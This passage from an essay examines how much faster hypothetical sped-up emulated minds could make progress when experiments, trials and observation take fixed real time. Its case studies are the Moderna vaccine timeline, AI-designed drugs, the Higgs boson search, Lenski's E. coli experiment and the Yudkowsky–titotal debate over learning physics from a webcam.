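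Much of this dispute is about how AI acquires its skills. An AI system that learns by trial and error needs a reliable score for each attempt. An em would already have the judgement of the person whose brain it copies, so it could do philosophy without a checker, as people do now. But it would have less protection from its own mistakes than in mathematics, where Lean can reject a false step before anyone builds on it. A kilo-em philosopher could spend centuries of subjective time building on a bad argument before a human colleague had finished reading it. Other kilo-ems could object sooner, although copies of the same person might all miss the same flaw.

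Mathematics is unusual because its feedback is both quick and reliable. A drug trial can reliably show that a treatment fails, and a training run can do the same for a new AI method, but the researchers have to wait for the result. Philosophers can get an objection within minutes and still not know whether it is right.

### Three questions about a project

A project is purely cognitive if its material, feedback and success all lie in thought or computation. Such a project has no waiting time except for computing.

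Any other answer adds a wait. Let M be the time needed to obtain material from the outside world, and S the time the world takes to deliver success once the work is finished. If the project also needs n rounds of outside feedback, one after another, and each takes a time L, then

W = M + nL + S.

The same kind of work can pass or fail depending on what the person wants from it.

| Project | Material | Feedback | Success |
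|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Definitions and known theorems | A proof checker | A correct proof, or one that others understand |
| Novel | Language, memory and imagination | The author's judgement, or readers | A book that satisfies its author, or one with many readers |
| Philosophy | Arguments, and sometimes scientific findings | Objections | A better view, or wider agreement |
| Software | Code and a description of the task | Tests, or users | A program that meets the description, or one that people use |
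| Chess | The rules and past games | Opponents and computer analysis | Stronger play, or a title |
| History | Documents and objects | Further evidence and other historians | An accurate account, or one that others accept |

A proof need not wait for the physical world if its author wants only to know that a theorem is true. The material needed for the proof is usually in the literature. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite technique from his own work in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems.

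Explaining a proof to other people can take much longer than finding it. The computer scientist Henry Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that one of OpenAI's papers explained routine material at length and introduced its main idea deep in the text, as if it were obvious. He adds that the Lean proof gave him no understanding. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as a form of raw research data, and says that it has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. If the goal is for human mathematicians to understand the proof, a fast mind has to wait for them to read it.

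Writing a novel requires no laboratory, but an author who wants to know whether human readers find the ending convincing must wait for them to read it. A 90,000-word novel takes about six hours to read at 250 words a minute, which a kilo-em would experience as 250 days. Editors take longer because they have other work. If an editor needs six weeks for each of three drafts, the kilo-em waits a total of 345 subjective years for comments. A novel written by a kilo-em for other kilo-ems would avoid this delay, since its readers would finish it in about 22 seconds of calendar time.

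A fast mind can do philosophy without waiting for the physical world when it works only with arguments and imagined cases, but not when the answer depends on a fact that nobody has established, such as how a particular part of the brain works. A philosopher who wants to persuade humanity also has to wait while people read, argue and change their minds.

How much software work must wait for the physical world depends on the task. Automated tests can show whether a program sorts sample lists correctly, and a formal proof can show that it will sort every possible list correctly. But finding out whether a new menu will confuse office workers requires people to use it, and some problems appear only after months of use.

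Chess easily qualifies as work done in thought because the rules decide who has won. A kilo-em can practise against a computer or another kilo-em, and study its mistakes as soon as the game ends. If a human opponent thought for three minutes over a move, the wait would feel like 50 hours to the kilo-em. A kilo-em that wanted the human world title would have to play many such games, although it could probably become a much stronger player without them.

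Historians can do a great deal with documents that are already online, but they often need material that is not yet available. Suppose an archive holds a million pages, each of which takes two minutes to read. A person reading without a break would need almost four years, and a kilo-em would need about 33 hours. But if the pages exist only on paper, a machine that scans 1,000 an hour would take nearly six weeks running nonstop, which the kilo-em would experience as 114 years. Other evidence is still underground, where archaeologists have to dig it up, or has not been found at all.

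### How much human work passes

No survey measures what share of human activity can proceed without waiting for outside events. The closest substitutes are estimates of how many jobs people can do from home and how many tasks AI can speed up.

In a widely used study, *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. They started with descriptions of almost 1,000 occupations from O*NET, a US government database based partly on surveys of workers. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, it required daily work outdoors or if operating vehicles was very important to it. They then combined the results with employment figures.

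Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked human raters and the language model GPT-4 whether AI could at least halve the time taken by individual tasks in the same database without lowering their quality. By these ratings, a language model alone could do this for about 15% of tasks, and a model with additional software built around it could do so for between 47% and 56%. AI has improved greatly since then, but newer ratings of this kind would still leave out the time spent waiting between tasks.

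Both methods therefore overstate how much work is free of waiting. Dingel and Neiman classify nearly all legal jobs as suitable for home, but a lawyer at home still waits for the court. Suppose a case lasts 18 months, with five weeks spent on the lawyer's own work and the rest spent waiting for the other side and the court. A kilo-em would finish the lawyer's work in less than an hour, but the case would still last almost 17 months. They also count nearly all teaching as possible from home. A kilo-em could prepare a year of lessons in a few hours, but human pupils would take just as long to learn from them.

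The share of jobs that pass all three questions is probably far below 37%. Computer and mathematical occupations, where purely cognitive projects are most common, make up less than 4% of US employment, and many people in them also wait for customers or colleagues. But many jobs that fail include some tasks that pass. For example, an architect can compare a hundred designs for a house before construction starts.

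These figures also leave out unpaid activity. A fast mind that reads, composes music for pleasure or plays chess with an equally fast friend may not have to wait for the physical world. Such pursuits could take up much more of its life than of a human's, if they stay worthwhile for that long. The present mix of jobs reflects what people will pay for, much of which is food, housing and care for human bodies.

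## Curing a disease

Medical researchers have to wait for living things to grow, fall ill and recover. Medicine is therefore the usual example of the experimental bottleneck, where more or faster thinking adds little because experimental results are too slow or too few. The best-known statement of the idea is *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, on his blog The Technium.

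### Kelly's argument

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was answering a scenario in which a superhuman AI learns to design proteins within hours, orders some from laboratories and has working nanotechnology two days later. Some people who believed this scenario hoped the AI would go on to cure cancer and ageing within a few years.

Kelly argues that existing data do not settle how cells age, so nobody could work it out by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. The missing data have to come from experiments on living things, which take days at least, and often months or years, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. A computer could run a model of a cell much faster, but researchers would still have to check the model against real cells in real time. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, but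 he expects many generations of experiments on living organisms before anyone achieves immortality.

The weakest part of the argument is its starting point, because nobody knows how much a better mind could learn from existing data. In protein folding, existing data made better predictions possible than people had managed to make. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes, where a laboratory would once have taken months or years to determine each one. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. AlphaFold needed those experiments, but it made new ones unnecessary for many proteins.

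In a later post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly adds that people overrate intelligence even within science. He argues that imaginative or persistent researchers often succeed where the cleverest fail, and that solving problems also takes intuition and experience. This objection is stronger against a clever machine than against an em, because an em would have a person's imagination and persistence, though it would still lack the data.

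### A reply to Kelly

*Think Twice* (2013), a blogger's long reply to Kelly, asks how much data a mind needs to reach a conclusion and whether anyone could run experiments faster than people do now.

On the amount of data, the reply points to inventions that people could have made much earlier. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build hot-air balloons, but the first known flight took place in 1783. The reply also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits of information. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. But the portrait is a poor example, because the participants had already seen other pictures of Napoleon, and someone who had never seen his face could not work out whose it was from the pixels alone.

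The reply lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, learn more from each, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. It describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at the same time, using 23 nanolitres of each. The machine increases throughput, but each test takes as long as before. Faster thinking helps most with choosing which experiments to run.

The reply also argues that people might stop ageing without fully understanding it, if they could repair the damage faster than it builds up. This has some support in medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it worked. But they learned that it was effective by giving it to patients, and a treatment for ageing would need the same kind of test.

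### The Moderna vaccine

The COVID-19 vaccine made by Moderna, a US biotechnology company, took very little time to design. It contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, so designing it mostly meant choosing a genetic sequence. Chinese authorities shared the virus's sequence on 11 January 2020, and according to Moderna (2020), its researchers and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) finalised the vaccine's sequence two days later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the virus's sequence was shared.

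A kilo-em could have done two days of design work in about three minutes. The vaccine would have arrived just under two days sooner, and the other 340 days would have felt to the em like about 930 years.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Calendar days | Subjective years for a kilo-em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the first batch | 13 January to 7 February | 25 | 68 |
| Testing and shipping the batch | 7 to 24 February | 17 | 47 |
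| Preparing to give the first dose | 24 February to 16 March | 21 | 57 |
| Early trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | 364 |
| Main trial and application | 27 July to 30 November | 126 | 345 |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 | 49 |

Some of the waiting had happened before the pandemic. Moderna told shareholders that the design drew on two years of work with the NIH and on the virus's similarities to the one that causes MERS, another respiratory disease. The company had also tested mRNA vaccines on more than 2,000 volunteers in nine trials since December 2015.

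### Which parts could have been shorter

**Making the product.** Enzymes assemble mRNA in a vessel, so Moderna did not have to grow a virus in eggs or cells, which many older vaccines require. Better equipment might shorten the 25 days further. The standard sterility test for a batch takes 14 days, because the laboratory has to wait to see whether any microbes grow.

**Early trials.** Moderna's first trial gave 45 healthy adults two injections, 28 days apart, at one of three doses, to check safety and the immune response. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* notes that a second trial, to settle the dose, started in May. The first participants still had months of follow-up ahead of them then. Overlapping the trials further would have saved more time but exposed more people to the vaccine before anyone knew much about its safety.

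**Recruitment.** The main trial compared the vaccine with a placebo, an injection with no active ingredient, in about 30,400 people. Recruitment ran from late July to late October, according to NEJM Journal Watch. More clinics and staff could have shortened those three months considerably.

**Infection among participants.** The main analysis counted only cases of COVID-19 that began at least 14 days after the second dose, so no participant could count as a case until six weeks after joining, which a kilo-em would experience as 115 years. After that, the wait depended on how fast the virus was spreading. If n people receive the placebo and each has a chance r of falling ill each week, the placebo group produces about nr cases a week. The vaccinated group adds very few if the vaccine is highly effective. With 15,000 people on the placebo, the 151 cases that Moderna planned for would take about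 ten weeks to occur at a weekly risk of one in 1,000, and almost two years at one in 10,000.

The virus spread quickly. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) records 95 cases by 7 November, 90 of them in the placebo group. Two weeks later there were 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group, which gave an efficacy of 94.1%. A larger trial would have collected cases sooner. Researchers could also have infected volunteers deliberately, but this would have put the volunteers at risk, and a small trial of that kind would miss rare side effects.

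**Follow-up.** The FDA wanted at least half the participants to have been followed for two months after their second dose, because side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks and because it wanted some confidence that protection would last. The trial took nearly four months to meet this requirement, and would have needed about 88 days even if everyone had joined on the first day.

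**Review.** The FDA took 18 days to review the application, including a meeting of outside advisers. If all of that time went to reading and discussion, a team of kilo-ems could have finished in 26 minutes, and the vaccine would have arrived about 5% sooner.

If recruitment and review had taken no time, the first trial had lasted only six weeks, and enough participants had caught the virus, the project would have taken about 172 days, half as long as it did. That total includes the same 42 days for making and testing the first batch. A kilo-em would still have experienced the 172 days as about 470 years.

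Amodei thinks that mRNA vaccines should arguably have taken about two months to approve, instead of nine. On Moderna's schedule, two months would have left less than three weeks to count infections, even if the company had gone straight to the main trial, and would not have met the FDA's follow-up requirement. Later results suggest that the vaccine did not need so much caution, though nobody could have known that in the spring of 2020. *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults* reports that its efficacy was still 93.2% after a median of 5.3 months.

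The trials were necessary even though the design from January turned out to work. The German company CureVac also made an mRNA vaccine delivered in tiny fat particles, but *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19* puts its efficacy at only 48.2%. The vaccines differed in chemistry and dose, and CureVac tested its vaccine while newer variants of the virus were circulating. A mind with a better theory of immunity might have predicted which design would do better, but it would have needed data to establish the theory.

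Moderna did save time by preparing early to make millions of doses. Its president, Hoge (2021), recalled in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee* that the company was already preparing when it had no proof that the vaccine worked. This reduced the wait for doses after the trial, but did not shorten the trial itself.

### Why Amodei expects a tenfold speedup

Amodei, a former biologist, agrees with Kelly that superhuman intelligence would not solve every problem in days. But he rejects the view that it would add little because data and institutions hold science back. He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where more pilots are useless if there are no spare planes. More intelligence may be useless in the same way if a laboratory is short of something else. He therefore asks how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task, which he calls the "marginal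 returns to intelligence".

Several things limit those returns in biology:

- **The speed of the physical world.** Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human studies years or decades.
- **Data.** Biologists have plenty of measurements, but few that clearly isolate one effect from thousands of others.
- **Complexity.** The chemistry of the body has so many connected parts that it is hard to change one of them predictably.
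- **Human constraints.** Regulation and bureaucracy slow down clinical trials in particular.

Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these limits in time, but not the laws of physics.

He bases his tenfold estimate on the view that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy searching. Many of the projects were also cheap, and some could have succeeded years earlier. He argues that if AI made such discoveries ten times as often, the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress could happen in five to ten years.

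His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. He says people had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use. The example is weaker than he suggests. Researchers noticed the unusual DNA sequences in 1987, but they didn't demonstrate that the sequences provide immunity until 2007, when they exposed bacteria to viruses in an experiment. The editing tool followed in 2012. A faster thinker might have guessed the purpose of the sequences much sooner, but would still have needed to test the guess.

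The argument from skill is better, although it depends on Amodei's impression of the field rather than a count of discoveries. His estimate also assumes a huge number of AI researchers who both think fast and direct laboratories. A single kilo-em with one laboratory would have far more ideas than it could test.

Amodei is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. These views are consistent if each research project has a long minimum duration but almost any number of projects can run at once. Suppose every major advance needs five year-long rounds of experiments, done one after another. A thousand teams working in parallel would finish nothing in the first four years, but could all finish in the fifth.

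### Better ideas and fewer trials

Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months. Researchers need large trials to distinguish such a small benefit from chance, but they could use smaller ones to test a better drug.

A more effective drug can be tested on fewer patients. Let d be the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much results vary between patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual significance level, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group. That is 400 if d is 0.2 and 16 if d is 1. A drug that works five times as well therefore needs one twenty-fifth as many patients, and recruiting them would usually be much quicker.

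However, a smaller trial may take just as long as a larger one. If the outcome is survival after a year, each patient must be followed for a year, whether there are 32 patients or 800. The Moderna trial had a clear answer after 95 cases instead of the planned 151, but it still needed the two-month follow-up.

Small trials also miss rare side effects. About 15,000 people received Moderna's vaccine in the main trial. A group that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 5,000, but only about a 14% chance if it affects one in 100,000. A more effective vaccine would not improve those odds.

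Better ideas can also reduce the number of failed trials. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If a company tested candidates one after another, and each had a 10% chance of success, it would need ten attempts on average, compared with two if each had a 50% chance. If a full set of trials took six years, the average wait would fall from 60 years to 12. Companies already shorten the wait by testing several candidates in parallel, so the saving would be smaller in practice. Even a company whose ideas were always right would still need one six-year set of trials to convince everyone else.

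### A drug found with AI

Rentosertib is one of the most advanced drugs to come out of AI-led research. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease with no known cause that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify an enzyme called TNIK as a target and to design a molecule that blocks it. The work took about 18 months from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

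The drug then entered ordinary clinical trials. The first tested its safety in 78 healthy people, and a separate one in China had similar results. The Beijing hospital PUMCH then led a trial in 71 patients at 22 centres, which it describes in *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The results appeared in Nature Medicine in 2025.

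The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose, 60 milligrams once a day. In the placebo group it fell by 20.3 millilitres. This is encouraging in a disease where lung capacity normally declines, but each group had only about 18 patients. A single patient who gained an extra 360 millilitres would have raised the group's average by 20.

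On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a phase III trial, the large comparison that regulators usually require before approval. The company calls it the world's first phase III trial of a drug developed with generative AI. It expects to enrol 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks. If recruitment takes a year, the last patient will finish in the autumn of 2028. The 52 weeks alone would feel like almost 1,000 years to a kilo-em.

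Another drug, zasocitinib, is closer to approval. The software company Schrödinger and its partner Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it with the help of physics-based simulation and machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. It treats psoriasis, a skin disease. In a direct comparison, it cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for an existing drug of the same type. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that Takeda, the drug's developer, has results from nearly 3,000 patients and that an FDA decision is due in mid-March 2027.

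So far, AI has shortened the search for these drugs much more than their testing. Rentosertib may still fail, and two drugs are too few to show whether AI improves a drug's chances of success.

### Early measurements that stand in for later ones

Researchers can shorten some trials with a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. In pulmonary fibrosis, for example, lung capacity after 12 weeks can stand in for how a patient will fare over several years. A 12-week wait would feel like 230 years to a kilo-em, compared with 5,000 years for a five-year wait.

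To rely on a surrogate, researchers need evidence that when a treatment improves the measurement, it improves the outcome too. The best evidence comes from several completed trials that recorded both. A correlation between better measurements and longer life is not enough, because both might result from patients being healthier to begin with.

In a well-known case from heart medicine, drugs improved a surrogate, the patients' heart rhythm, but more than doubled their death rate. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs on patients in whom they were known to suppress the irregular beats. In results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

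COVID-19 vaccines had a more successful surrogate, the level of antibodies that block the virus. *Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies* describes how researchers compared antibody levels in Moderna trial participants 57 days after the first dose with later infections, up to March 2021. Once the link was established, regulators could judge updated boosters largely by antibody levels, without waiting for thousands of people to encounter the virus. But the surrogate was not available for the first vaccine, because the evidence for it came from that vaccine's trial.

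### Simulated cells

A good enough simulation would replace some of the waiting with computation. A researcher could try a million drugs on a simulated cell and take only the best few to the laboratory. A reader commenting on a later republication of Kelly's essay argued that experimenting on a model is a form of thinking if the model captures enough of reality.

Kelly objects that people have to check the model against real cells. *Think Twice* accepts this, but argues that once they have confirmed part of a model, a fast mind can use that part at full speed. Testing a model of how the liver breaks down drugs might take years, but afterwards a fast mind could use it to answer thousands of questions about similar drugs in minutes. The time savings end when someone asks about an unfamiliar kind of drug, because the earlier tests may not apply to it.

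Researchers check a model by having it predict results that they did not use to build it. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* distinguishes benchmark tests, which compare predictions with known data, from prospective tests, in which a laboratory runs new experiments. It cites rentosertib as a case that combined the two. A fast mind can run benchmark tests almost immediately, but it has to wait for the laboratory to run prospective ones.

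Whole cells are also hard to simulate. In 2012, Jonathan Karr and colleagues published a model of a very simple bacterium that included all 525 of its genes. The computer took about ten hours to simulate one cell dividing, roughly as long as a real cell takes to divide. Computers have improved since then, but a human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and many diseases involve billions of interacting cells.

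*Think Twice* suggests that a civilisation able to emulate a human brain could also simulate simpler living things. This may be true of some living things, but an em needs to reproduce only the processes that affect thought and behaviour. A model can predict which signals a neuron will send without predicting how the neuron will age or whether a drug will poison it.

Kelly's objection is strongest for ageing. A simulation might predict that a drug adds ten years to human life, but a direct test would take decades. Amodei hopes that better cell and animal models will give results sooner. Researchers can already test treatments on nematode worms, which live for about three weeks, and on mice, which live for two or three years. To a kilo-em, a worm's lifespan would feel like nearly 60 years and a mouse's like up to 3,000 years. A treatment that worked in both animals might still fail in people.

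## Learning physics from experiments and from few observations

Physicists study simpler things than the human body, and a few short equations describe most of what they have observed. So a fast mind might be able to replace more experiments with thought in physics than in medicine. How much it would gain depends on why the experiments take so long. The search for the Higgs boson and a famous experiment on bacteria, for example, both took a very long time, but for different reasons.

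### The Higgs boson

In 1964, Peter Higgs and several other physicists proposed a field that fills all of space and gives some elementary particles their mass. Higgs pointed out that the field implied a new particle, now called the Higgs boson. Physicists could not work out from the theory how heavy the particle was, so they did not know how powerful a machine they would need to make one. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, finally found it with the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together in a circular tunnel 27 kilometres long.

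| Stage | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| From the prediction to the first workshop on the collider | October 1964 to March 1984 | 19.4 |
| Design, research on magnets, and approval by CERN's member states | March 1984 to December 1994 | 10.7 |
| Construction, up to the first beam | December 1994 to September 2008 | 13.7 |
| Repairs after an electrical fault, and a cautious restart | September 2008 to March 2010 | 1.6 |
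| Collisions, up to the announcement | March 2010 to July 2012 | 2.3 |

A kilo-em would have experienced the whole wait as nearly 48,000 years. The particle caused almost none of that wait, since a Higgs boson breaks up after about 10⁻²² seconds. CERN needed two years of collisions because only about one in every few billion produces a Higgs boson, and most Higgs bosons break up into particles that look like ordinary debris. A collider that produced twice as many collisions per second would have produced the same evidence in half the time.

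### Bacteria in twelve flasks

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started growing twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* to find out how repeatable evolution is. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations. According to *Return of the coli*, on the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's website, the populations had reached 82,500 generations by late 2025.

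The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot feed on when oxygen is present. A paper quoted in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli* reports that more than 30,000 generations passed before any population evolved the ability to use it, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. One population could use it by generation 31,500. At 6.6 generations a day, reaching that point should take 13 years, but interruptions extended it to about 15. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) adds that none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability after 30 years.

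More flasks would have helped only partly. If the ability to use citrate had depended on a single lucky mutation, a hundred times as many flasks would probably have produced it much sooner. But when the researchers thawed old frozen samples and let them evolve again, they found that the ability depended on earlier changes in the same population. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* explains that the bacteria had first adapted to feeding on acetate, a waste product of their neighbours. This seems to have made access to citrate slightly useful instead of harmful. Those earlier changes had to spread through the population one after another.

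### Apparatus time and object time

The wait for an experiment's result has two parts. Apparatus time is how long people take to build their equipment and collect enough data with it. Object time is how long the thing under study takes to do what they want to observe. Nearly all the wait for the Higgs boson was apparatus time, and a mind with thousands of years to think about magnets might have shortened it a great deal. Much of the wait for the bacteria was object time.

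Better equipment can sometimes remove the time an object spends idle. Lenski's bacteria use up their glucose within hours and then go without food until the next day. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* notes that microbes can go through up to tens of generations a day. At 24 a day, bacteria fed continuously by a machine would reach 31,500 generations in 3.6 years. However, bacteria that never run out of food would evolve differently, and a kilo-em would still wait 3,600 subjective years.

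A researcher can save more time by asking a narrower question. In 2016, a group at the University of Idaho reported *E. coli* that could use citrate after as few as 12 generations. Citrate was almost the only food available, so any mutant that could eat it had a huge advantage. The result shows that *E. coli* can acquire the ability quickly, but not what the bacteria do over 15 years when they can grow without it. Jeffrey Barrick, who took over Lenski's experiment in 2022, compared a longer run to a bigger telescope, according to UT Austin.

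### *That Alien Message*

Kelly's argument about thinkism would apply to both cases, since in each the missing data had to come from the world. The best-known counterargument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, imagines a civilisation that thinks very fast and learns an enormous amount from data that arrives very slowly.

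The civilisation is a version of our own in which the average IQ is 140 and people as brilliant as Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to flicker, one star each second. Each flicker is either bright or dim, so it carries one bit of information. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when about 4.2 million bits have arrived. The pattern almost repeats every 16,384 bits, which suggests that it is a picture with rows of that length. After years of work, two theories survive. In one, the picture shows objects in five-dimensional space.

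Ten years later a second picture arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to rule out the other theory. The third picture, after another ten years, shows how the objects accelerate, and physicists have to make a major change to their theory, although much of it survives. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Eventually, people work out that the senders are rather slow-witted aliens who run our universe as a simulation, and humanity escapes from it. This takes half a billion years of human time and three days of alien time. Humans in the story therefore think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, who send a new picture about every five milliseconds of alien time.

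Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information available to him. He then makes the much bolder claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He says it might still prefer Newton's simpler theory, but it would take Einstein's seriously.

The story is a weaker argument against experiments than it first appears. Even the best physicists in it cannot get the equations fully right from the first two pictures and need to see more. Before they escape, the people in the story also read a few of the aliens' physics papers and learn from the experiments in them.

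### How much a bit can tell

Yudkowsky's claim rests on a result from information theory. Finding the right hypothesis among 2ⁿ equally likely ones takes at least n bits, because a yes-or-no answer rules out, on average, at most half of the remaining hypotheses. Twenty bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million.

By this standard, the laws of physics seem to take little information to specify. If the equations of general relativity fit into a computer program of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, then the first picture in the story contains about 500 times as many bits as the program, and a single frame from an ordinary webcam contains even more. People had watched things fall for thousands of years before Galileo worked out that the distance an object falls grows with the square of the time.

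The ideal reasoner in Yudkowsky's argument uses a method called Solomonoff induction. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight, so that each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's starting probability. It then compares any two hypotheses, A and B, by how well they predicted the data:

odds of A against B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true) / (probability of the data if B is true).

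No real mind could do this, because it would take infinite computing power. The formula also exposes a weakness in the argument. If A and B predict the same frames, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many frames arrive. Yudkowsky accepts this limit and says that a bit provides no information about a quantity it is not correlated with. The argument therefore depends on how many of the millions of bits in a video of an apple help to choose between theories of gravity.

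### Two apples and a breeze

Almost none do, according to titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name and published a long reply in 2023. titotal concedes that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the shift in its markings suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame reveals acceleration. After that, each new frame shows more of the same, and titotal asks what frame 21 could add to the first 20.

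Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, so titotal works out whether a webcam could see two apples do so. If each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

In ten seconds, this force would move each apple by just over a nanometre. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of this because of a division error.) If one pixel covers a millimetre, the movement is nearly a million times too small to see. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times this force. Two apples falling side by side would therefore look like evidence against Newton's law of gravity, since they speed up in the same direction and show no visible attraction to each other.

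In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, using lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal argues that nobody runs such an experiment by accident, because someone has to remove everything else that could move the balls.

### Theories that fit the same data

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. Several theories fit the data, so the data alone cannot show which is true. titotal lists some alternatives to Newton's theory that would fit the video equally well. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, objects might speed up by nature, or the camera might be on a spaceship accelerating upwards. Newton's explanation needs an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of metres away, so a mind that had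 never heard of the Earth would have little reason to prefer it.

Even a mind that guessed the Earth was there could not tell from watching an apple fall how the Earth's pull changes with distance. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre. If it weakened with the cube instead, an apple dropped from one metre would end up only about 26 nanometres from its position under Newton's law. The corrections from general relativity are smaller still, about one part in a billion at the Earth's surface.

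Some of titotal's readers suggested that the mind might get the answer from light instead, because lenses bend different colours by different amounts. titotal replies that even a full spectrum would not help, because the spectrum of a glowing object depends on its temperature, and the mind would not know what temperature is. titotal also reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and of grass were computer-generated. General relativity was not used to make them, so no mind, however intelligent, could have discovered it from them.

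titotal reads Yudkowsky as saying that a superintelligence would think relativity fairly likely, and the calculations refute that. They don't refute the weaker claim that it would think of relativity at all. In fact, one of titotal's rival explanations helped Einstein to find the theory. In 1907 he realised that a person in a closed box could not tell whether the box was standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space, and he made this the starting point for a new theory of gravity. A very good mind might take the same step after watching an apple. It would then have relativity on a long list of possible theories, with no way to move it to the top.

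An AI model can learn to predict orbits well without finding Newton's law, which is a small example of underdetermination. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated orbits until it could predict where planets would go next, even in solar systems it had not seen. When they trained it further to give the force on each planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between sets of solar systems.

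More data of the same kind might not have helped. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a similar model to represent Newton's forces by limiting its input to the planet's most recent positions. When the model was given a long stretch of each orbit instead, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. This supports Yudkowsky to some extent, since a better assumption, that only recent positions matter, got more out of the data. But the researchers chose that assumption knowing that Newton's law has this form.

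### Einstein and the orbit of Mercury

General relativity is a good test of both views, because Einstein built it from very few observations. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses it to argue that great theories don't come from spotting patterns in large amounts of data. Astronomers knew of only one thing wrong with Newton's theory. Einstein relied mainly on two facts: the speed of light does not depend on the Earth's motion, and all objects fall at the same rate, which experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion. The work took him about eight years, from 1907 to 1915. If all of that was thinking, a kilo-em could have done it in three days.

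The one known fault concerned Mercury's orbit, an ellipse that slowly turns. The pull of the other planets explains most of the turning, but in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that 38 arcseconds per century remained unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Later astronomers raised this figure to 43.

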